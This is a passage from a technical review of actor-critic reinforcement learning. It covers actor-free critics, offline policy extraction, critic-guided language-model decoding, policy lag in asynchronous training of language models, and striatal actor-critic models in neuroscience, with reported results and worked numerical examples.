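Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, remove the actor altogether. Their critic, called Q3C, has a form whose highest point is easy to find. For each state, one network proposes a fixed number of actions, called control points, and another gives each of them a value. The critic's value for any other action is a weighted average of the control points' values:

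Q(s,a) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (|a − aᵢ|² + c·(y_max − yᵢ))

Here aᵢ is a control point, yᵢ is its value, y_max is the highest of these values, and c controls the smoothing. Q is a weighted average of the values, so it cannot exceed y_max. As the action approaches the control point whose value is y_max, that point's weight grows without limit and Q approaches y_max. The agent can therefore find the critic's best action by comparing the short list of control point values, however many peaks lie between the points.

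The idea dates from 1993, but earlier attempts to use it with deep networks performed poorly. Korkmaz and colleagues found that the control points tended to bunch at the edges of the permitted range, so they added a penalty for points close together. They also made each value depend explicitly on its action, so the network cannot give two identical control points different values. The table shows the average returns over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

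| Task | TD3 | Q3C |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,113 (888) | 3,206 (407) |
| Walker2d | 4,771 (560) | 3,977 (880) |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 (1,077) | 9,469 (949) |
| Ant | 5,168 (673) | 3,698 (1,315) |
| Restricted pendulum | 783 (349) | 1,000 (0) |
| Restricted Hopper | 1,407 (1,163) | 1,974 (1,170) |
| Restricted HalfCheetah | 2,277 (2,037) | 4,358 (1,503) |

Q3C did better on all three restricted tasks, although the difference on restricted Hopper is small relative to the variation between runs. On restricted HalfCheetah, an older method whose critic is quadratic in the action scored even higher, at 4,867. A quadratic has only one peak, so representing several peaks was not essential on that task.

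Apart from exploration noise, an agent of this kind has a greedy gap of zero by design, yet it did clearly worse than TD3 on Ant. How much perfect agreement with a critic helps depends on how good the critic is. But this comparison changes both the critic and the actor, so it gives weaker evidence about which one caused the worse result than removing Jain and colleagues' extra actors does.

### Extracting a policy from a fixed dataset

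When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, extrapolation error makes the critic's preferences risky to follow, so it is natural to blame the critic for a poor result. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training critics without any actor and then turning each critic into a policy in several ways. Any difference between policies made from the same critic must then come from the method used to extract them.

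The experiments used three methods of value learning. A form of the SARSA algorithm estimates the value of the behaviour that produced the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) gives more weight to the better recorded actions, which brings its estimates close to the value of the best behaviour in the data without evaluating unrecorded actions. Contrastive reinforcement learning applies to tasks with a goal and learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random.

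They combined these with three methods of policy extraction:

- Weighted imitation trains the actor to copy recorded actions, with a weight of exp(α(Q − V)) on each. A larger α favours highly rated actions more strongly.
- The gradient method trains the actor to raise Q at its own output, as DDPG does, with an added term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.
- The sampling method trains an actor to imitate the data, draws N actions from it, and takes the one with the highest Q.

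The experiments covered eight environments, with eight runs per setting and 15,488 runs in all. Park and colleagues also varied how much data the critic and the actor received. The table gives average scores for five of the 16 combinations of task and critic.

| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah with exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
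| Kitchen manipulation, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Ant in a large maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 combinations, counting 52 against 53 and zero against zero as matches. By the same scores, it also matched or beat sampling in 15 of 16, with the ant maze as the exception. Park and colleagues found that the choice of extraction method often affected performance more than the choice of value learning method.

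The robot that collects cans shows why weighted imitation can waste a good critic. Suppose that on a low battery its records contain 5% recharging, 90% waiting and 5% searching, and the critic correctly values these actions at 11.25, 10 and 8.8. With α = 1, the actor learns to recharge only 16% of the time and to wait 83% of the time, because waiting is so common in the data. Raising α to 5 increases recharging to 97%, but 5% of the records then carry nearly all the weight, so a neural network has much less data to learn from. Park and colleagues observed severe overfitting of this kind when they used a high α on a small dataset.

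Weighted imitation also keeps the actor's output within the range of recorded actions, whereas the gradient method can go somewhat beyond it. Going beyond it helps when the critic's slope is right just outside the data, and the results suggest that it often was. But the scores above use the strength of imitation that worked best in each setting. When Park and colleagues compared fixed strengths in a maze task, an intermediate one worked best. The gradient method's results depended mainly on how much data the critic had when imitation was weaker, and on how much data the actor had when it was stronger.

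### Correcting the actor while it runs

Even a well-extracted policy can fail in states that the data do not cover. Park and colleagues measured how far an IQL actor's actions were from an expert policy's on three groups of states: the training data, held-out data, and the states the actor reached when it ran. When the agent continued learning from new experience, in many of the environments the error fell only on the states the actor reached. That error also best predicted performance.

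They then tested whether the critic could correct the actor in the new states. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the actor's action and shifts it in the direction in which Q rises:

new action = a + β·∇Q(s,a)

The method shifts the actor's action along the gradient of Q with respect to that action, and β sets the size of the shift. If Q rises by 4 per unit of force and β is 0.05, the robot applies 0.2 units more force than its actor chose. This takes one line of code and leaves the actor and critic unchanged.

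Their other method, test-time training, updates the actor itself on the states it encounters. It raises Q at the actor's output and penalises departures from the policy learned offline. The critic stays fixed, so any improvement comes from information the critic had already learned from the dataset.

Both methods outperformed ordinary IQL and the sampling method in many of the eight tasks, often by large margins, with eight runs per task. In those tasks, the critic's slope was therefore useful even in states where the actor was inaccurate. But both methods depend on the local slope, so they would leave the cart's actor at its lower peak of 8.

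### Selecting among imitated actions

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue against training an actor on an offline critic. They warn of a feedback loop between the actor's drift and the critic's extrapolation errors. They instead train one network only to imitate the recorded behaviour, and a separately trained critic chooses among N of that network's proposals when the agent runs.

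The evidence of drift comes from three actors trained on a simulated ant that plays football. A region meant to contain 95% of the imitating actor's actions left out 6.8% of them, compared with 16.8% for an actor trained on the critic's gradient and 31.3% for one trained by weighted imitation. The critic tended to rate the outside actions more highly. This shows that the actors moved in the direction the critic favoured, but the test did not measure the returns of those actions, so it does not show that the critic was wrong. The test also used a two-dimensional projection, so an action outside the region may still appear in the data.

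Lin and colleagues used 30 robot tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. Training the actor on an IQL critic gave an average success rate of 47.9%, while letting the critic choose among N imitated actions gave 68.5%. They picked the best N for each task from the same results they report, which favours their method. In four tasks, the best N for the IQL critic was 1, so the critic had no choice to make. An actor trained on a contrastive critic did better than any of their selection methods in two of the six environments. In the large ant maze, it succeeded 88% of the time, against 49% for the best selection method.

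A comparison on a puzzle task separates the effect of selection from the effect of leaving the critic out of the actor's training.

| Success rate on the puzzle | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor trained on the critic | 32% | 64% | 72% | 65% | 69% | 66% |
| Actor trained only to imitate | 0% | 32% | 64% | 76% | 78% | 76% |

Letting the critic choose among four actions proposed by the actor more than doubled the success rate, even though the actor had already trained on the critic. The best result with an actor trained only by imitation was about seven points higher, but that difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in either setting. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the critic choose.

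The feedback-loop explanation also fits IQL poorly. As Park and colleagues point out, IQL trains its critic without the actor's actions, so a drifting actor cannot make the critic worse. The actor can still exploit the critic's existing errors. Park and colleagues' preference for the gradient method does not directly contradict these results, since the two papers used different tasks and actors. Lin and colleagues' imitator is a flow model, which can represent several separate clusters of actions and so may give the critic better proposals to choose from.

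Offering the critic more proposals eventually hurt performance. On a task where a robot arm moves two cubes, success with two critics changed as follows.

| Proposals | IQL critic | Transitive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% |

The transitive critic learns values for long journeys by combining those of shorter ones. Choosing at random from 32 proposals gave 6.7%, so both critics' rankings were useful even at the largest N. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the critic overrating unusual actions, which are more likely to appear in a larger set.

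### Critics of unfinished text

A language model trained with PPO can also have an actor and a critic. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The critic estimates only V, but the next state is the current text plus the new token, so the critic can evaluate the result of each possible token before the model adds it.

Developers usually discard the critic after training and let the actor write alone. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a search over continuations. Before each token, their method repeatedly explores a tree of possible texts. At each branch it follows the token with the highest score:

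score = Q(s,a) + c·p(a|s)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Q(s,a) comes from the critic's values for the texts explored beyond that token. p(a|s) is the actor's probability for the token, N counts earlier visits to a text, and c sets the weight of the second term. When the search reaches a new text, the critic evaluates it, and that value updates the averages along the path back to the start. The method then picks a token according to how often the search visited it.

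The actor's probabilities largely determine where the search goes at first. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the critic's values matter more. In one example, the task was to continue the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" positively. The actor's most likely next word was "bad", but the search chose "person" and the continuation became positive.

The search raised the share of texts with the required sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive targets and 26 for negative ones, with similar fluency and diversity. It also reduced toxicity by 34% in relative terms. Human judges preferred its output on both tasks, so the gains were not just an artefact of automatic scoring. For chatbots trained to be helpful and harmless, the win rate in human comparisons rose by only 5 percentage points.

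The same critic was much less useful for choosing among finished texts. When Liu and colleagues generated 50 continuations and used the critic to pick one, the sentiment results improved little or not at all. The search may do better because it can change a poor choice before the rest of the text follows from it. It also uses the actual reward function whenever it reaches the end of a text, so not all of its improvement comes from the critic.

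### Critics that barely rank steps

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, because a step can look reasonable and still lead to a wrong answer much later. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) examined PPO's critics on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters that solved school and competition problems. The critics often misestimated the chance of reaching a correct answer. They were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps, so letting such a critic overrule the actor would mean choosing a step almost at random.

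The replacement estimates V by returning to a partial solution, letting the current model finish it K times, and averaging the rewards, which are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the average before a step from the average after it shows how much that step helped. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success.

These estimates are noisy too. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the difference estimated from 16 continuations from before the step and 16 from after it has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. But these errors average out over many updates, whereas a critic's bias can push training in the same wrong direction each time. Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only this part of PPO. Their method solved more test problems than ordinary PPO and matched the competing methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of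 the time, even though it had to generate more text.

Other methods drop the critic without replacing its judgement of individual steps, which also leaves no greedy gap to measure. GRPO and RLOO generate several answers to the same problem and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so every token in a correct answer receives a signal of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one receives −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these signals.) A mistaken step in an answer that ends correctly therefore gets the same signal as the step that solved the problem. These methods can still compete with PPO, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the poor quality of PPO's critics may explain why.

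### When to overrule the actor

A critic can make large errors and still be worth following if the errors are equally likely for all candidates. Suppose the candidates' true values and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the critic's choice from two candidates is then worth 0.40 more than a random one, and its choice from 32 is worth 1.46 more. The critic overrates its choices by the same amounts on average, but adding candidates never lowers their average true value.

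The decline in the cube task therefore suggests a different kind of error, in which the critic overrates rare, poor actions. Suppose 79% of proposals are ordinary and worth 10, 20% are good and worth 14, and 1% are bad and worth 6. The critic rates the first two kinds correctly but rates the bad ones at 16. The average true value of its choice is 10.8 with one proposal, 12.8 with eight, 11.8 with 32 and 8.2 with 128. With eight proposals, the critic usually finds a good action that a single draw would probably miss. With 128, there is at least one bad proposal 72% of the time, and the critic chooses it.

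Overruling the actor is therefore most likely to help when the actor is stuck or has copied mediocre behaviour, and the candidates resemble actions whose results the critic has learned from. On a fixed dataset, no new returns correct the critic, so the candidates must be limited to guard against its mistakes. Lin and colleagues found the best limit by running the agent and counting its successes. They could not have found it from the critic's values, because adding candidates can never lower the highest value in the set.

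## Policy lag in distributed training runs

The experiments so far mostly compared a critic with a single current actor. In large training runs, much of the data comes from older copies of the policy. This policy lag is a mismatch between two versions of the actor, but it also affects the critic, which learns from the older version's behavior.

### How old copies stay in use

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind for video games and three-dimensional navigation tasks. Each worker copies the newest policy and runs it for a fixed number of steps (100 in the navigation tasks). It then sends the learner the states, actions and rewards, along with the probabilities its copy gave to the actions, and fetches a new copy. Meanwhile, the learner trains on batches from many workers. If a worker copies the policy after update 1,000 and the learner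 uses the data after update 1,006, the policy lag is 6 updates.

(Espeholt and colleagues call the workers "actors", which is a different use of the word from the learned policy.)

Designers accept the lag because it saves time. In a synchronous system, every worker waits for the slowest one before the next update. The largest configuration of IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second, compared with about 50,000 for a distributed version of A3C, an earlier method, although IMPALA had more than twice as many processors.

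### Reweighting what the old copy did

Without a correction, a critic trained on old data estimates the value of the old policy. IMPALA's correction, called V-trace, starts from the probability ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the newest actor and μ is the copy that took the action. The critic then moves its estimate for the first state of a recorded sequence towards this target:

target = V(s₀) + ρ₀δ₀ + γc₀ρ₁δ₁ + γ²c₀c₁ρ₂δ₂ + …

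Each δ is the temporal-difference error at that step. The weights ρ and c are both the probability ratio, clipped so that neither exceeds its upper limit. If the two policies are the same and both limits are at least 1, every weight is 1 and the target is the ordinary on-policy target.

The ratios are limited because they are multiplied together across steps. If the newest actor is three times as likely as the old copy to take each of five recorded actions, the product is 243, and one lucky sequence could outweigh hundreds of others. Clipping c keeps these products small. This affects how fast the critic learns but not the values it settles on, which do change when ρ is clipped.

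Suppose there is one state with two actions, A and B, which give rewards of 1 and 0 and end the episode. The older copy of the actor takes A 20% of the time, and the newest actor takes it 60%.

| | Action A | Action B | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older copy | 20% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Newest actor | 60% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Probability ratio | 3 | 0.5 | |
| Ratio clipped at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Policy that the critic evaluates | 33% | 67% | 0.33 |

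The last row follows from a formula that Espeholt and colleagues prove for critics that store values in a table. The corrected critic learns the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to min(ρ̄·μ(a|s), π(a|s)), where ρ̄ is the limit on ρ. With ρ̄ = 1, this minimum is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for the other action, so the critic evaluates a policy that takes A one time in three, which neither version of the actor does. Raising the limit to 2 gives a value of 0.5. At 3 or above, the critic evaluates the newest actor exactly, and at 0.5 or below, it evaluates the old copy.

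This kind of error can make the actor learn worse actions in earlier states. Suppose a previous state offers a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and moving to the state in the table. Without discounting, moving is worth 0.6 under the newest actor, but a critic with ρ̄ = 1 estimates its value at 0.33, so the actor learns to take the certain reward. The actor then agrees with the critic, but the critic has evaluated a policy the actor no longer follows. The critic lags because its data is old, unlike in the two-timescale proofs, where it keeps up with the actor.

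Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1, the most biased of the three, worked best. They then compared corrections on five navigation and game tasks. To increase the lag, they drew half of each batch from a store of old experience. The table gives final returns on three of the tasks, averaged over the best three of 24 settings.

| Correction | Laser tag | Finding goals in a maze | Collecting fruit |
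|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 85.0 | 11.2 |
| Actor's update only | 26.4 | 204.8 | 41.6 |
| Actor and critic (V-trace) | 34.5 | 250.8 | 46.9 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the actor's update, so in these tasks policy lag did more damage through the actor's update than through the critic. Correcting the critic as well helped on four of the five tasks, but on the fifth, another maze, correcting only the actor did better, with 54.7 against 47.1. Without the stored experience, when the lag was small, the two corrections performed about equally well.

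### Lag 1 and lag 8 in a language model

Developers now train many language models in a similar way, with one group of processors generating responses and another, the learner, updating the model. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two runs with the same model, data, reward and optimizer. The only difference was that the learner sent new weights to the processors generating responses after every update in one run (lag 1) and after every eight updates in the other (lag 8).

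The lag-1 run's score on the evaluation benchmark stayed near 0.30. The lag-8 run did better at first, peaking near 0.34, but had fallen to about 0.14 by step 449. The mismatch between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained stayed within a narrow band at lag 1 but spiked sharply at lag 8. Only the lag differed between the runs, so it is the natural explanation for the collapse. But this is a single pair of runs, and Yang and colleagues do not claim it establishes a general threshold.

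Yang and colleagues show that the number of updates does not fully measure the mismatch between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. The generation and training programs use different numerical methods, so they can give different probabilities even with identical weights. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the two programs may even send the same token through different parts. Yang and colleagues therefore split the logarithm of the probability ratio into a part caused by updates and a part caused by the software.

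Suppose the writing program gave a token a probability of 0.48, and the training program would have given it 0.50 with the same weights. After several updates, the training program gives it 0.60. The log ratio is ln(0.60/0.48) = 0.223, of which 0.182 comes from the updates and 0.041 from the difference between the two programs. Sending new weights to the writing program more often would reduce only the part due to updates.

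Small per-token differences matter because responses are long. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the log ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 3. A response's ratio could then easily be 20 times too high or too low for reasons unrelated to its quality.

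PPO and GRPO usually apply the ratio to each token and clip it to an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token's ratio is outside the interval, the update no longer pushes it further out. Yang and colleagues propose narrowing the interval for the 10% of tokens with the largest mismatch. The upper limit of 1.2 would become 1.1 for the token in that group with the smallest mismatch, and 1.04 for a token with twice that mismatch. Their best variant, which also makes the two programs use the same parts of the network, scored 35.8% at lag 1 and 34.8% at lag 8 on a mathematics competition. These are the best scores observed during training, so they are a weak test of stability. The run that collapsed had also reached its best score shortly before collapsing.

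### Lag and learning rate together

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate and the synchronization interval, which is the number of updates between deliveries of new weights. They varied both because how much a policy changes depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using GRPO, without any added correction for old data. They define a collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward of the training responses, and check it against accuracy on separate problems.

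Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval, measured in updates, between receiving new weights. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to this interval, so the limit for a run that receives new weights every 32 updates is about a quarter of the limit for one that receives them every 8.

Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the interval made little difference. If an unstable run with a learning rate of 0.000004 collapses after 500 updates, halving the rate may stabilize it. If not, the run should collapse after about 1,000 updates. Experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, all at an interval of 16, followed the same timing rule with a different constant.

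A long period of rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a run is stable. In this study, "stable" means only that the run did not collapse before it ended.

Song and colleagues explain the two rules with a model of how outdated data affect the learner. Between deliveries of new weights to the workers, the newest policy moves away from the copy that wrote the responses, and the resulting error in the update can grow in proportion to the lag times the learning rate. The error returns to zero at each delivery. If the error pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved, and this direction persists from one delivery to the next, the policy can keep drifting. The optimizer rescales its steps, which limits the speed of the drift. At that limit, the distance the policy drifts depends on the sum of the learning rates and no longer on the lag.

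The argument assumes that the error reinforces the drift, which Song and colleagues do not prove. They prove a limit on the size of the error and acknowledge that parts of the GRPO update can oppose the drift. The two rules come from the experiments.

### Collapse without a critic

GRPO has no learned critic, so its collapse under policy lag cannot come from disagreement between actor and critic. The only mismatch is between two versions of the actor, or between two programs running it.

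GRPO uses a group average instead of a critic, but this average goes out of date in a similar way. Suppose an old copy of the actor solves a problem 25% of the time and the newest actor solves it 75% of the time. If two of eight responses from the old copy are correct, each correct one receives a signal of +0.75 before rescaling. In eight typical responses from the newest actor, six would be correct and each would receive +0.25. The signal for a correct answer is therefore three times as strong in the old group.

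If an actor-critic run collapses when policy lag rises, the critic may have contributed, but runs without a critic can collapse in the same way. Attributing the collapse to the critic would require a comparison in which the lag stays the same and only the critic changes.

It is also possible to make the update less sensitive to the age of the data. Zhang and Zhang train on groups of responses without using the ratio between the newest policy and the copy that wrote them. Their method gives each response an adjusted reward:

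adjusted reward = reward − β·ln(probability under the newest policy ÷ probability under a reference policy)

The reference policy is a recent copy of the learner, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For the policy that best balances reward and closeness to the reference, every response to a prompt has the same adjusted reward, so training reduces the differences within each group. For example, if β = 1 and two responses earn 1 and 0, their adjusted rewards start at 1 and 0 and become equal once the correct response has gained a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability relative to the wrong one. A learner can check whether the adjusted rewards are equal using responses from any policy that sometimes produces the responses that matter.

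In Zhang and Zhang's controlled tests, the learner made N updates on responses from one frozen copy of the policy before collecting more. They report that as N rose from 8 to 128, their method maintained its accuracy on mathematical problems, while GRPO and AGRO, a closely related method, became less accurate. Weighting GRPO's tokens with clipped probability ratios, much as IMPALA did, improved GRPO at N = 128, but it still performed worse than the new method.

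Regularly refreshing the reference policy during training raised the method's average score over five sets of problems to 46.6, from 33.0 with a fixed reference. A method can therefore tolerate old responses and still need a recent reference.

### Where the delay builds up

When experimenters vary only the lag, they can attribute a difference in the outcome to it, at least for the model and task they tested. Their results do not show which lags arise in practice. Song and colleagues' model of lag, for example, leaves out the time that finished responses spend in a queue. The same number can also mean different things across studies. In Song and colleagues' model, an interval of 8 produces lags from 0 to 7, averaging 3.5, while for Yang and colleagues a lag of 8 means that a typical batch is eight versions old.

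Logs from production systems could show how lag varies when nobody is controlling it, but logs alone could not establish its effects. Lag tends to rise when responses get longer, for instance, and responses may get longer because the model has improved or because the problems have become harder. The closest evidence comes from research runs in which the system itself produced the lag and the researchers recorded it.

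Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, did both kinds of study. In the controlled part, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model and varied only the maximum lag allowed in the training data. Higher limits slowed learning during the first 400 steps, most clearly at a limit of 8. The effect was milder than the collapse Yang and colleagues saw at lag 8, but a limit of 8 also lets in much fresher responses.

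The lag of each response has two parts. Generation lag builds up while the model is writing the response, and waiting lag builds up after the response is finished, until the learner uses it. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes half of a response, version 12 writes the rest, and the learner uses it at version 17. The average token is one version old when the response is finished, and the response then waits for five more updates, so the average total lag is six versions.

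In the recorded runs, the workers produced responses faster than the learner could use them, so finished responses piled up. Every update added one to the lag of each response still waiting, while generation lag stayed relatively steady. If 640 responses are waiting and the learner uses 128 per update, a response waits for about five updates on average. This delay has no benefit because the learner is always busy.

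Li and colleagues discard some responses when too many are waiting. With a target of 256 and a pool of 640, the rejection rate would gradually approach 60%. Discarding the oldest responses first would tend to remove the longest ones, which often belong to the hardest problems, so their method gives generation lag less weight when the newer policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. Average accuracy on six sets of problems was 18.7% higher than in an unfiltered run of the same duration. The method also matched synchronous training with 47.1% less computing time.

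The filter leaves the rule for updating the policy unchanged, so the improvement came from the choice of data. But the backlog depended on how Li and colleagues divided their processors between generation and training. A system with fewer processors for generation could have a smaller backlog, or none, and most of its lag would then come from generation.

### Bringing the critic back

GRPO also creates some delay. It usually compares eight responses to the same prompt, so the first to finish waits for the slowest while the learner keeps updating the policy. A critic makes groups unnecessary because it can supply the expected reward for a single response. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with two actor-critic methods on mathematical problems, which the model solved either in text alone or with a Python program.

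LiSAO, the simpler of the two methods, trains on one response per prompt from the start. Its critic begins as a copy of the language model and at first predicts rewards very badly. Bai and colleagues measure this with the explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the returns. A critic that always predicted the average return would score 0. The critic trained alone for ten steps before the actor began to learn. At that point its score was about −3 on the text problems and −5 on the tool problems, so the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of the returns, respectively.

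Li²SAO avoids learning from this critic too early. At first it generates eight responses per prompt, and the actor learns by comparing them, as in GRPO. Meanwhile, the critic learns which responses in a group succeed. Once its predictions have been good enough for ten steps in a row, training switches permanently to one response per prompt and the critic guides the actor. One requirement is that the critic ranks a successful response above a failed one in more than 65% of pairs, using a smoothed average. Training switches after 150 steps even if the critic hasn't met the requirements. The switches came at steps 142 and 137.

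| Method | Text problems solved | Tool problems solved | Hours, text | Hours, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6% | 61.8% | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| LiSAO | 61.9% | 63.2% | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 67.0% | 64.6% | 28.9 | 33.1 |

(The hours are for 500 steps with half of the processors writing responses. Giving GRPO more of them for writing reduced its times to 36.4 and 39.6 hours.)

GRPO had the largest policy lag in both tasks. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower lag of the other two methods to "single-response sampling, rather than the critic alone". The Li²SAO runs support this explanation. The critic was training from the first step, but the lag stayed similar to GRPO's until the switch and then fell sharply. The critic contributes indirectly, by supplying the comparison that a single response lacks.

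Bai and colleagues measured the lag but did not control it, so these runs cannot show how much of the higher scores came from fresher data. Another possible cause is the critic, which began to guide the actor at the switch and, unlike GRPO, can give different credit to different steps of a response. The lag figures are also slightly inconsistent between methods, because GRPO's come from training batches and the others come from newly written responses. In runs that recorded both, the figures from new responses were about one version lower.

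LiSAO's early results show that fresher data are not enough to ensure better performance. Its responses were less out of date than GRPO's, but after 200 steps its solve rate on the text problems was 11.1 percentage points lower. Bai and colleagues attribute the early deficit mainly to the untrained critic. On the text problems, however, LiSAO began to fall behind only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a single reward at the end of a solution gives even a working critic little information about the individual steps.

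## Studies of brains and human choices modelled as actor and critic

An experimenter can read the critic's values and the actor's probabilities directly from an artificial agent, but researchers who suspect that brains learn in a similar way have to infer both from neural activity and choices.

### A critic and an actor in the striatum

The usual proposal places both actor and critic in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain and help to select actions. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in a pattern that resembles the temporal-difference error, and they send fibres to both the ventral (lower) and dorsal (upper) striatum. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008) reviews evidence that the ventral striatum learns state values, as a critic does, while the dorsolateral striatum learns preferences for actions, as an actor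 does. In both regions, learning would change the strength of connections from the cortex. A connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active and dopamine arrives, and weakens when they are active without dopamine.

The wiring fits this proposal because the ventral striatum sends signals to the dopamine neurons that supply each region. Its value estimates can therefore influence the errors that train both the actor and the critic. An older version placed the critic in small patches of the striatum called striosomes and the actor in the surrounding tissue. Takahashi and colleagues cite anatomical objections to that version, but *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates*, a 2021 review, still treats striosomes as the critic.

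The critic in these models estimates only V, the value of each state rather than of each action, so a brain scan cannot reveal a greedy gap. Researchers instead look for separate learning signals for the actor and critic, or for choices that an actor's preferences explain better than learned values do.

### Learning with and without choice

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, scanned people while they chose between two images. One image brought fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In a matched task, the computer chose and the participant only indicated which image it had picked. A critic would predict rewards in both tasks, but an actor would learn which image to choose only in the first. Both tasks also included trials with a tasteless liquid, to control for the sensation of liquid in the mouth.

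Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks. In the anterior caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, it did so only when participants chose for themselves, and a direct comparison confirmed that the signal there was stronger with choice than without. This matches the proposal's prediction, but it shows only where a learning signal appears, not what each region learns from it. The prediction error was also computed using advantage learning, a related method, rather than an actor-critic model.

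The location also fits poorly with the later version of the proposal. Takahashi and colleagues restrict the habitual actor to the dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the putamen in humans. They assign the region corresponding to the caudate to a more flexible system that considers the specific outcome of each action. In *Human Dorsal Striatum Encodes Prediction Errors during Observational Learning of Instrumental Actions*, Cooper, Dunne and colleagues (2011) found that the dorsal signal does not require people to act themselves, since it also appeared when they learned about actions by observation.

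Participants in O'Doherty and colleagues' study saw only the outcome of the image they selected. Also showing the outcome of the rejected option makes it possible to separate two kinds of learning. If the rejected option would have given a reward, a learner that stores a value for each option should raise that option's value, just as it would raise the chosen option's value after a reward. A learner that stores only a preference between the two should instead shift away from its choice, so a missed reward should have the opposite effect on its learning signal from an obtained one.

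Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update*, found opposite effects of this kind in the striatum. They also found no effect of expected reward, which a value prediction error should subtract. They concluded that the signal is better suited to learning relative preferences between actions than to learning a separate value for each action. Their result supports something like an actor in the striatum, but makes it less clear that it also contains a critic.

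Some animal experiments do not fit a simple division of the brain into actor and critic. Atallah, Lopez Paniagua and Rudy (2007) report that rats need the ventral striatum both to learn a skill and to perform it, but the dorsal striatum only to perform it. In a standard actor-critic model, the dorsal striatum is the actor and stores what is learned, so disabling it during training should prevent learning. They therefore suggest replacing the critic with a "director" that guides the dorsal striatum. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* used recordings from individual neurons and found that most neurons carrying action values also carried signals related to state values, the policy or both. These neurons appeared in the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. The brain may therefore perform the computations of an actor and a critic without keeping them in separate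 places.

### Cocaine and a silent critic

If the ventral striatum is the critic, damage there could leave an actor that still learns, but from a poorer signal. Takahashi and colleagues use this idea to explain recordings that two of them had published with other colleagues in 2007. One to three months earlier, some rats had received repeated doses of cocaine, while control rats had received saline. The rats then learned to respond to an odour that signalled a sugar solution and to hold back after one that signalled bitter quinine. Once the rats had learned this, the experimenters swapped the meanings of the odours.

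In the control rats, ventral neurons began to distinguish the odours before the rats responded accurately. Dorsolateral neurons did so later, as performance improved. The cocaine-treated rats had far fewer ventral neurons that distinguished the odours and slightly more dorsolateral neurons that responded to them. These rats learned new problems but adapted to far fewer of the reversals.

The rest of the account is a model in which the damaged critic gives every state the same value. Without discounting, the values in the temporal-difference error then cancel, and only the immediate reward remains. The actor can still learn an action that is rewarded immediately. But if a rat has to press a lever and then walk to a food tray, the lever press produces an error of 0, so the actor never learns to press.

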